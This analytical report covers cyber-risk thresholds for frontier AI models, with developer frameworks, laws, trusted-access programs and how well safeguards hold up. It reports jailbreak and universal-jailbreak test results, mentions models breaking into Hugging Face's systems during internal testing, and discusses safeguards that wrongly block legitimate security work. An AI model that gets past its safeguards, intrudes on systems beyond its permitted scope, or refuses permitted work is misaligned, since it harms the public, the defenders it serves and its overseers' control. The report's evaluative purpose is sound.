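Words such as "meaningful" leave a threshold open to conflicting interpretations. In the invented trial from earlier, 4 of 20 novices succeeded without a model and 8 of 20 with one. A cautious developer could call this a doubling, and therefore meaningful, while a developer in a hurry could point out that chance alone would often produce such a gap. Both descriptions would be correct, and the threshold provides no rule for deciding which one to act on.

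A yes-or-no cut-off treats a model just below the line the same as one far below it, even though expected harm rises gradually. The Berkeley network would instead give a probability for each of several levels of risk, so a company could tighten its safeguards step by step. But staff can argue for months about whether a 35% chance of "intolerable" risk is too high, and a rule that forbids release above a single line leaves less room for such arguments. Several companies compromise by using more than one level.

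The neglect of common attacks seems the most serious of the four complaints. In the dollar model for Mythos Preview, simple crimes made up nearly $50 billion of the added yearly harm and the most sophisticated attacks only about $0.25 billion. The company thresholds concentrate on the sophisticated attacks, though Meta's third threshold covers mass fraud and Microsoft places help with simple phishing at its Medium level. The common trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose, reliable completion of AISI's 32-step range, would remove the vagueness but still miss most of the fraud.

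A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, raised a related objection that the High threshold's emphasis on automation could exclude a model that makes human hackers far more productive without replacing them. The post also said the Critical threshold sounded extremely high. Astra met that threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI published the framework.

### Why the industry finds limits hard to set

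The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers still have to use their own judgment about what counts as "significant" uplift, and that there is limited consensus on best-practice security. A threshold for "hardened" targets therefore depends on two unsettled terms.

Limits are harder to set for cyber risks than for some other dangers because the targets keep changing. New vulnerabilities appear and maintainers patch old ones, so a model's abilities can become more or less dangerous even if the model stays the same. An ability that looks advanced this year may be routine defensive practice next year. Any limit on finding vulnerabilities also restricts the people who fix them.

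The Forum also asks whether a threshold should measure a model's help to one attacker or to all attackers combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 novices each have a 1% chance of carrying out a damaging attack, and a model raises this to 2%. The help to any single novice would seem small, and a trial with 80 people in each group would almost certainly miss it, but the model would add 1,000 successful attackers. Another model might help only one government team, which then does more damage than all the novices. Frameworks contain little about such highly skilled groups, according to the Forum, although Microsoft's Critical level does mention experts with ample resources.

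Companies can't agree on the evidence either. The Forum thinks no single test is likely to show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it remains unclear which combination of tests would. Its partial list of cyber benchmarks in company reports has nine entries, seven of which were each cited by only one company. SWE-bench Verified, one of the two that several companies used, tests ordinary software repair. Two developers could therefore say their models are below a similar threshold after measuring quite different things.

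The Forum would keep capability thresholds as a compromise between computing power, which is easier to measure but tracks danger poorly, and risk estimates, which track danger directly but are unreliable. It suggests using computing power to pick out models that need attention, then comparing each one with a reference model to see whether its abilities have materially changed.

The Forum's members would have to follow any stricter rule, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty of writing one. The difficulties are real, but they are mostly reasons to put a date on a limit and revise it later. For instance, a company could list the software versions and security settings it means by "hardened" and update the list every six months.

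### Anthropic's two documents

In January 2026 the Forum listed a cyber threshold for Anthropic, the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks." Anthropic's policy at the time treated this as a capability to investigate, without the fixed set of safeguards it required for biological weapons. Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, left cyber out. Its four thresholds cover known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel types of such weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. Anthropic (2026) lists three more versions by the end of May, and its summaries of them mention no new cyber threshold.

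California requires large developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risk. To comply, Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which includes cyber offense in a tiered system for evaluating models. Anthropic's separate voluntary policy has no cyber threshold.

The scaling policy gives no reason specific to cyber, but it defines catastrophic risk very narrowly. Its examples are "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and few cyberattacks would approach that scale. Anthropic also wanted to keep the policy focused on its most central measures and to address other legal obligations elsewhere.

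Anthropic (2026) gave broader reasons for the rewrite. The company had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated," because tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed one. It also concluded that a single company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place. It therefore dropped a promise to reduce risks to acceptable levels regardless of what rivals did, and made some new commitments depend on rivals' actions. The ambiguity is a problem for cyber too, but it can't explain why Anthropic removed cyber and kept biology, because biology was the company's own example of an ambiguous case.

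The effect was visible in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, a 186-page review of the dangers from its models. The report gave cyber offense no chapter, rating or threshold of its own, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document. The blogger still considered cyber the biggest cause of change in the report. Cyber affected the rating for misalignment, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, and was part of the case for keeping data on customers' use of the most capable models for 30 days.

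In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it "odd, even now," for Anthropic to exclude cyber from the core threats. He understood the argument that cyber isn't catastrophic enough on its own, but thought Anthropic had to deal with it in practice. His earlier *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* described flexibility as the fundamental design principle of the rewritten policy.

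Mowshowitz has the stronger case, although a policy about threats to human survival can reasonably leave out ransomware. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from general release because of its cyber ability when the policy contained no cyber threshold. The decision may well have been right, but outsiders could not judge it against the policy or tell what would have led Anthropic to decide differently.

### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

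OpenAI already had a written cyber limit when one of its models may have reached it. On August 7, 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of new test results. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at High.

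Without waiting for proof, OpenAI moved work on Astra into isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and monitored every use of the model as an agent. It paused internal work that didn't yet meet these requirements. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

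The pressure increased because other OpenAI models had separately broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training while OpenAI strengthened its controls. Fortune (2026) reports that the break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, but not Astra.

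OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can either develop working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Besides the exploit tests described earlier, OpenAI's experts had tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working exploits.

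This evidence mostly supports the first condition. One browser and one operating system are a small sample from which to infer "many" systems, though both kinds of software run on a great many machines. The evidence for whole attacks is weaker, since the outside testers at Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. The "Critical" label therefore doesn't mean that Astra can break into any well-defended company unaided. OpenAI was still right to apply it, because its rule requires only one of the two conditions and an attacker can supply the missing steps.

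In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm." It released the model to the general public two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The public version lacked the most advanced cyber functions, which went first to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through its trusted-access program, Daybreak.

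The whole process took less than four weeks. The threshold led OpenAI to restrict its own staff and delay a product it wanted to sell. But public release depended on whether the safeguards were good enough, not on the designation, and the framework sets no figure for how good they must be. OpenAI tested the model, assessed the safeguards and made the final decision itself.

The decision also means that every more capable model will get the same label as Astra, because Critical is the highest level in the 2025 framework. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presented a new model for security work as "a major leap in security research," but the framework has no higher level to reflect such a leap. OpenAI had already said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also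 from November, described safeguards for each stage from research to public release. These are an improvement for models in development, but they don't replace a statement of how much cyber harm would be too much.

### Publishing a limit and enforcing one

Few laws would let an official overrule a judgment like OpenAI's. Most require a company to publish its limit and keep to it. The table lists these duties separately from the powers that governments have or would have over a model they consider too risky.

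| Rule | What the developer must do | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework with its own thresholds, follow it and report serious incidents | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same | Seek up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Define acceptable risk and keep within it | Impose large fines, or restrict or recall a model |
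| US vetting order of June 2026 | Nothing, since participation is voluntary | Test the models that companies submit |
| US export controls | Obey the restrictions | Bar foreign nationals from using a model |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Submit to evaluation | Ask a court to block a model |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's governance framework mentions deaths and financial damage but not injuries. The difference could matter in an attack on hospitals, which might injure far more people than it killed.

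For cyberattacks, the definition covers only those that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. A ransomware gang that directs the model itself probably falls outside it, however much the gang steals. The state-sponsored spying campaign of 2025, in which AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, might fall outside it too, because people still supervised the operation. So the $1 billion figure that risk modelers borrowed from California comes from a definition that excludes most of the human misuse they are trying to measure.

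California's SB 53 requires a large developer to explain the thresholds it uses, but doesn't tell it where to set them. A developer can comply by publishing a lax threshold and following it. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than the $1.2 million that OpenAI spent searching for flaws in Linux. New York's law uses the same amounts of harm as SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's.

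These laws still do some good. A company that has published a threshold can't quietly loosen it after an unfavorable test result, and employees, journalists and competitors can check whether the company follows what it published. Anthropic's compliance framework exists because California required one, so without the law its cyber tiers might not be public.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it must define tiers of risk (including for cyber offense), state what level they accept, and not proceed with a model whose risk is unacceptable. Signing is voluntary and Meta declined, but the Act still applies to Meta. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover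 or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its recall, though a recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

Under the Code, each company still chooses its level of acceptable risk, but it should define at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. Astra appears to have reached the last cyber tier in OpenAI's May framework, whose wording matches the Critical threshold. If so, OpenAI needs a fourth tier to meet the Code's terms, and the Commission can ask about the missing tier.

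The United States has intervened more forcefully than its written rules suggest. In June 2026, export controls made Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable to every customer for part of the month, although no published cyber threshold had triggered the controls. In August, the administration briefed companies on a process for evaluating models before release, but the framework didn't define what would count as a sufficient national risk, according to Axios. California, by contrast, requires a stated limit but has no power to stop a model.

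Both leading American developers have asked for federal rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, calls for public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment, and for security requirements on developers and the services that run their models. Anthropic wrote that Congress should override state laws only if it enacts a rigorous federal system at least as strong as the measures Anthropic proposed.

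In October 2026, Politico published the confidential text of a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, in The Next Web, reported that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. It also reported that the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

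There is a good argument for involving a court, because the June controls showed how suddenly an administration can cut off a product, and a judge could make officials produce their evidence. But an "imminent" standard would exclude most of the harm from cyber misuse. In the dollar model for Mythos Preview, nearly all the added harm is ordinary crime, and an extra attack on critical infrastructure would succeed only once in several centuries. A government lawyer who accepted every figure in that model still could not show that a catastrophe was imminent. The standard would also put the burden of proof on the government, whereas British safety law puts it on whoever creates the risk. And if the developer planned to publish the weights, the court would have to rule before they were uploaded.

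## Restricting access once a limit is crossed

When a model crosses a limit, its developer can still offer some of the model's capabilities to the public and reserve the rest for people it trusts. The controls reduce risk more when they stop attackers more reliably, and they hinder defenders more when they block honest users by mistake more often.

### The limited release of Mythos Preview

The first large case of restricted access was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 to only about 50 organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that the company warned the model might be used for cyberattacks if software makers couldn't first test it against their own defenses. The release was part of Project Glasswing, a partnership Anthropic set up to give those defenders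 a head start.

A precautionary rule supports this choice, because a developer can widen access later but can't undo what attackers have done with early access. The net benefit is harder to judge, because nobody knows how many attacks the partners' fixes prevented or how many flaws the excluded defenders would have fixed in the same months.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which brought the total to about 200. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Even if only 200,000 needed them, the partners would be about 0.1% of that group.

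In the same announcement, Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public. The release was consistent with the June announcement because Anthropic had been calling for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Fable 5's were strong but deliberately imprecise. They blocked a lot of harmless security work so that the public could use the model for everything else.

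Later public models follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, and OpenAI held back Astra's most advanced cyber functions when it released the model. Access to the restricted versions has widened quickly. In April only about 50 organizations could use a Mythos model, but since October a freelance researcher with a paid Claude subscription has been able to apply for access.

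### Six checks on one request

The first check is identity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to show a physical government photo ID and sometimes take a live selfie. Organizations give a legal name, address and registration number. This deters criminals who won't reveal who they are, but does little to stop a government's front company. Honest applicants lose privacy and time. Anthropic aims to answer basic applications in two days and those for offensive testing in two weeks, which is too long for a hospital in the middle of a break-in. High demand currently makes the wait for offensive testing even longer.

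The next check is eligibility, because a real name doesn't prove that someone needs the capability. A small firm that wants to use Claude for authorized break-in tests may have to show a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognized certificates, and a recent report or client reference. These requirements would exclude a front company set up last month, but also a legitimate firm of the same age. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page gives other grounds for refusal. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organization to hand over its access, and it is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

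The third check is the model's own training to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests for advanced work such as developing exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with all its safeguards and 2.0% after OpenAI removed the separate screening system. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Removing the screening system made almost no difference for these requests, and professionals needed a differently trained model. The drawback of relying on training is that a tester with written permission to attack a network may get the same refusal as a criminal, because the model usually can't confirm the permission.

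Automated screening is the fourth check. Classifiers examine both the request and the model's output, and can stop an answer that the model was willing to give. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems
- high-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it
- low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find
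- benign uses, such as debugging and installing patches.

Fable 5's classifiers aim to block the first two groups and also a large share of the third. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin. It makes dangerous requests less likely to get through, and a user who slips just past the classifier usually gets only low-risk help as a result. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, so honest users generally still get an answer, though a weaker one.

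These classifiers don't cover fraud that involves no malicious software or other cyber element, though Anthropic has separate classifiers for some neighboring topics. The dollar estimate for Mythos Preview included email fraud against businesses, so a developer can't assume that good cyber screening removes all the harm it counted.

The fifth check is monitoring what an account does over time, because requests that seem ordinary one by one may add up to an attack. OpenAI now monitors more of high-risk users' history and makes Astra refuse a broader range of their requests. Monitoring requires records. Anthropic says it keeps data from Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, then deletes it unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. A bank or hospital may therefore have to leave private code and details of its weaknesses with an outside company.

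As a last check, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Suspension prevents further misuse, but the user keeps any exploit the model has already written. A mistaken suspension could take a tool away from defenders while they are fighting an intruder. A small administrative error can have a similar effect, because if an organization exceeds its number of approved users in one of Anthropic's upper tiers, all its workspaces lose access until it fixes the problem.

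### The programs compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each run a trusted-access program. The terms below are as of late 2026. Project Glasswing's members are moving into Anthropic's Specialized Access tier.

| Program and tier | Who can join | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations, and individuals such as maintainers and independent researchers | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real |
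| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations with proof of offensive testing work, up to 75 users each | Authorized break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations that test critical systems, reviewed with the US government, up to 25 users each | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on older models |
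| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organizations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Google, Fairwind | Governments, infrastructure operators and core technology firms first | A Gemini model for cyber defense and a tool that writes patches |

Anthropic offers its newest models at every tier but limits the tasks each tier allows, so a volunteer maintainer can use Mythos 5.2 to confirm a flaw but not to develop attack tools. OpenAI also limits which models each user can access. Under its current terms, a Daybreak Blue user gets GPT-6.2 Astra with ordinary safeguards, and GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval even within Daybreak Red.

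OpenAI began in February with a pilot that let verified users do higher-risk security work with GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In May it added a limited preview of a specialized model (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026), and in August it added the Blue and Red tiers. The current terms are narrower than OpenAI's earlier descriptions. In August it described both tiers as open to approved individuals, but individuals can now apply only for Blue. In September it planned to extend access to Astra's advanced cyber functions through Blue, but Blue users now get them only inside an organization approved for Red.

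Google opened Fairwind in September with more than 650 partners, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). The company checks applicants' security history and record of ethical conduct. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* limits use to partners' internal security teams, forbids them to share or resell access, and requires them to track how their employees use it. Fairwind's partner count can't be compared directly with Glasswing's 200, since Google and Anthropic offer different models. The terms of Anthropic's and OpenAI's broader programs don't give membership totals, so outsiders can't tell from them how many people have access with reduced safeguards.

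Rules on data storage have become more flexible. Anthropic's verification program once rejected organizations that had arranged for the company to store none of their data, according to an early application form, *Cyber Use Case*. Organizations with an existing exemption from data storage can now join, and Anthropic plans a system that will run safety checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI treats approval for Daybreak and exemption from data storage separately.

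Another way to widen access is to give customers a model's results without access to the model itself. Since August, business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their own code through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but can't ask the model for an attack. Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access, which seems right. However, a list of flaws in a customer's code would still help anyone who stole it.

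### How well the safeguards work

The most quoted figures come from OpenAI, which reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, so these tests don't measure how often the models refuse ordinary malicious requests. The share of attempts that succeeded fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

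The gap may overstate how much safer Astra is. OpenAI explains in the system card that it built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models do worse on them. Half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognize the test. The jailbreak tests also leave out the classifiers that protect the public version, so real users should find Astra harder to misuse than the 91.5% suggests.

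But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 36% of the time. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, the figure would be 93%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a person learns from each refusal and the developer may notice the pattern. OpenAI also runs tests in which an automated attacker adapts over several turns and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. These tests better indicate what a persistent criminal could get.

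Outside tests of safeguards have had mixed results. AISI's experts examined the safeguards on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as Mythos Preview, and found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. It worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. So while Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to 50 organizations, skilled testers could get prohibited help from a public model that was nearly as good at AISI's 32-step attack.

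Fable 5 has done better. Insurance Journal (2026), citing Anthropic, reports that an outside bug bounty, which rewards people for finding weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that governments, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours on testing in total. According to Anthropic, the US government's testers at CAISI agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

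These hours of testing are reassuring but limited evidence. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, 1,000 hours without one is compatible with an average of one every 330 hours or so. A hundred people on a criminal forum could put in about 330 hours in an afternoon, although most of them would be less skilled than the testers. Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

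The number of jailbreaks is also a poor measure of danger, because some reveal only harmless information. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily people can find it. A jailbreak that adds no ability beyond existing tools counts as informational. A common scale would help officials decide when to act, but this one lets a developer lower the rating of an unchanged jailbreak as rival models improve.

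There is less useful evidence on wrongful blocking. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks and covers all sessions, most of which presumably have nothing to do with security, so it isn't an error rate. If a tenth of sessions involved security and all the blocks fell on those, a 5% overall rate would mean that the safeguards interrupted half of security sessions. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

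Developers can reduce these errors without giving up all the protection. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer wrongful blocks than Fable 5's did at launch, although they still trigger more often than those on the less capable Opus 5. The classifier that Anthropic added after Amazon's report in June increased wrongful blocks. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz defends Anthropic's caution, arguing that the alternative to a Fable that sometimes hands over to Opus was to use Opus all the time, since Anthropic wasn't going to give the public Mythos. This is a good answer for most customers, but it doesn't help a security worker whose job is mainly the blocked tasks.

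### Why most flagged users are honest

Even an accurate check mostly flags innocent people when attackers are rare. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 is malicious and that a check flags 95% of malicious users and 1% of honest ones. Among a million users:

| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 |

The check flags 10,940 people, of whom 950, or about 9%, are malicious. A developer that suspended everyone flagged would shut out more than ten honest users for each attacker.

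Human review of flagged users makes the result much better. If reviewers suspend 90% of the flagged malicious users and mistakenly suspend 2% of the flagged honest ones, they remove 855 attackers and 200 honest users. At 15 minutes a case, the review takes about 2,700 hours. Reviewers need to see what the user did, which is why Anthropic requires data storage by default.

Suppose the developer makes the check stricter, so that it catches 99% of attackers but flags 5% of honest users. It then catches 40 more attackers and flags about 40,000 more honest users, or roughly 1,000 for each additional attacker. This may be acceptable if those users get an answer from a weaker model, but not if they lose their accounts.

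The same arithmetic explains why vetted users can reasonably face lighter screening. If identity checks reduce the malicious share to 1 in 10,000, more than 99% of the users that screening interrupts will be legitimate. But attackers gain more from stealing or faking trusted access, so they may concentrate on it. A developer shouldn't assume that its approved users are safer than the public until it has tested how many attackers pass the identity checks.

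### Saxe's case for wide access

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks developers have restricted access too much. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) calls for frontier cyber capabilities to be widely available through developers' own services, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can examine their software before they release it. He also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI, because a skilled and well-funded team can already break into almost any organization without it. Attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on a service where dedicated staff will watch and block them, particularly when they can run open models privately. AI that can write convincing scams had been available for years, but Saxe saw no sign by July 2026 that it had transformed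 crime.

Much of this is persuasive. Restrictions certainly fall on defenders, and a criminal who fears detection has a reason to go elsewhere. But the attackers in the two 2025 cases described earlier, the extortion of 17 organizations and the Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign, used a monitored service. Anthropic detected both, which supports Saxe's confidence in monitoring, but by then the extortionist had already attacked his victims. The point about skilled teams also has little bearing on unskilled criminals, who account for most of the added harm in the dollar estimate for Mythos Preview.

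Saxe's policy works best for misuse that unfolds slowly enough to interrupt. A developer can monitor a new account for a week and close it before a long campaign of intrusions gets far. Monitoring helps much less against someone who needs only a single exploit for a worm, because the harm may begin after the conversation ends. This suggests applying his approach to vulnerability finding, code review and most testing, while keeping stricter limits on the most dangerous exploits. Anthropic's tiers have moved in that direction since July.

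Having many defenders helps only if the flaws they find get patched. Maintainers are already far behind on patching, and wider access to a model that finds more flaws won't fix that by itself. Wider access could help if people use the model to check reports and write patches, so Saxe's argument would be stronger if developers tied access to that work.

### Who gets to choose the defenders

Selective access also gives a lot of power to the few companies that decide who gets it, and they make money from the organizations they admit. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organizations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security firm with access can find flaws and build products that a firm without it may not be able to match.

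They have some good replies. If unrestricted access is too dangerous, someone has to choose who gets access, and the developer knows most about what the model can do. Google's program gives defenders a third place to apply. The selection rules are now mostly public, and OpenAI says that buying its services doesn't guarantee a place in Daybreak.

The conflict of interest remains, because the developers also sell security products. Anthropic put Mythos 5 into its own Claude Security in August, when the version for partners' products was still "coming soon." Partners can now apply to offer some defensive products, but Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. Anthropic has a real safety reason for that limit, which also protects it from competition. At present, a rejected applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days. An outside body could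 hear appeals from rejected firms and check whether the developer applies the same rules to its own products.

Another complaint is that the first programs favored large organizations. Choosing partners whose failure could affect 100 million people makes sense when places are scarce, but it gives low priority to volunteers who maintain small software projects. Anthropic now admits individual maintainers to Defense Access and funds groups that help open-source projects. These measures address much of the complaint, but volunteers must still prove their identity, pay for a plan and adopt stronger login methods before they start work.

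Poorer countries have a stronger case. The largest benefit they get from Glasswing may be that Microsoft or a Linux developer fixes software that everyone uses. But no partner abroad is likely to examine a tax system written for one country's government. A local team may lack the certificates, registrations and audits that the upper tiers require. Anthropic could also exclude all of a country's defenders because it worries that their government would force them to hand over access, which they can't change. The US government helps review Specialized Access, which adds another obstacle for states it distrusts.

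The least-equipped organizations may need security help more than direct access to the model. Google's charitable arm has put $36 million into 35 American clinics that give free security help to more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and local utilities. A small hospital with no security staff would probably gain more from such a clinic than from an account with fewer refusals. Extending the clinics to poorer countries would help more organizations without giving the model to many more people.

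### Stolen and borrowed accounts

Identity checks confirm who applied for access, but not who uses it later or for what purpose. A thief can steal an approved login, an employee can lend one to a friend, and a tester with genuine credentials can start working for criminals. The first two checks don't catch any of these cases.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer approves 1,000 organizations with 40 users each, and thieves take over 1 in every 2,000 accounts each year. That is 20 stolen accounts a year. If 500 attackers also apply under false names and 1% succeed, five more get in. In this example, the developer would gain more from better login security than from stricter interviews.

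Since September, OpenAI has required individual users of its Daybreak program to log in with hardware security keys, physical devices that a fake website can't copy as it can a password. From December 15, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins even at its lowest tier and ban long-lived API keys, the codes that software uses in place of a login. Its upper tiers also require background checks and devices that the organization controls. Small teams will find these rules the hardest to meet.

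The later checks still apply to a stolen account. Anthropic prohibits extortion and mass destruction of data at every tier, and a sudden change in an account's behavior may reveal the theft. A thief whose requests resemble the owner's ordinary testing work will be much harder to notice. Anthropic's Team plans also have a weakness, because approval covers every user in the organization, including those who do no security work.

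### What an auditor would have to measure

Refusal rates alone can't show whether these controls keep risk within a stated limit. An auditor would need to measure each way that an attacker can get through, and the cost to honest users:

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Attackers admitted | Submit applications from invented people and companies, and count the approvals |
| Ability available at each tier | Run the same attack tests through ordinary customer accounts with every safeguard on |
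| Resistance to persistent users | Give outside experts a fixed number of hours and attempts, and record what they obtain |
| Misuse that monitoring misses | Stage misuse on test accounts, and record the share detected and the time until suspension |
| Stolen, lent and reopened accounts | Confirm who is using a random sample of accounts, and track how many banned users return |
| Theft of the model itself | Test the protection of the weights and review past security incidents |
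| Wrongful blocks | Have independent experts judge a random sample of blocked requests, separately for each kind of user |
| Wrongful rejections and delays | Follow up with rejected applicants and record how long everyone waited |

An auditor would have to submit about 300 false applications, and see every one fail, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% succeed. Tests that stage misuse need a similar number of cases, and the staff who monitor accounts mustn't know which cases are tests.

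The auditor would then combine the first six results into an exposure factor for each type of attacker and compare it with the target. For Mythos Preview, the target was about 1.5% of the exposure under public access. Multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If the true rates of admission, usable ability and missed misuse were each 1.5 times the measured ones, exposure would be almost 3.4 times as high, and trusted access to Mythos Preview would miss its target.

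The audit also has to cover the same harms as the limit. If the limit includes fraud, tests of cyber classifiers that ignore most fraud can't show compliance. Audit results go out of date quickly. Anthropic reorganized its tiers in October and added a new Mythos model soon afterward, so an audit from September would not describe the current program.

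## When rival and open models already offer the capability

Restricting a model does the most good while attackers can't get the same ability elsewhere, and that period may last only a few months. Anthropic has kept Mythos 5 from the general public since June 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. The two models performed about equally well in tests on simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), so a criminal whom Anthropic turns away can now download a substitute.

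### The argument from marginal risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model publicly would add $3 billion of harm a year if no comparable model existed, and that restricting it costs defenders $0.5 billion a year. If 90% of the harm would come from attackers who can use an equally capable open model instead, the restriction prevents only the other 10%, or $0.3 billion, which is less than it costs. The restriction is worthwhile only if less than about 83% of the harm would happen anyway.

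Koessler and colleagues credit this approach to a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues on the societal impact of open models. They recommend it for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but want the increase stated in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, which is the central estimate, a 5% rise would add $25 billion a year.

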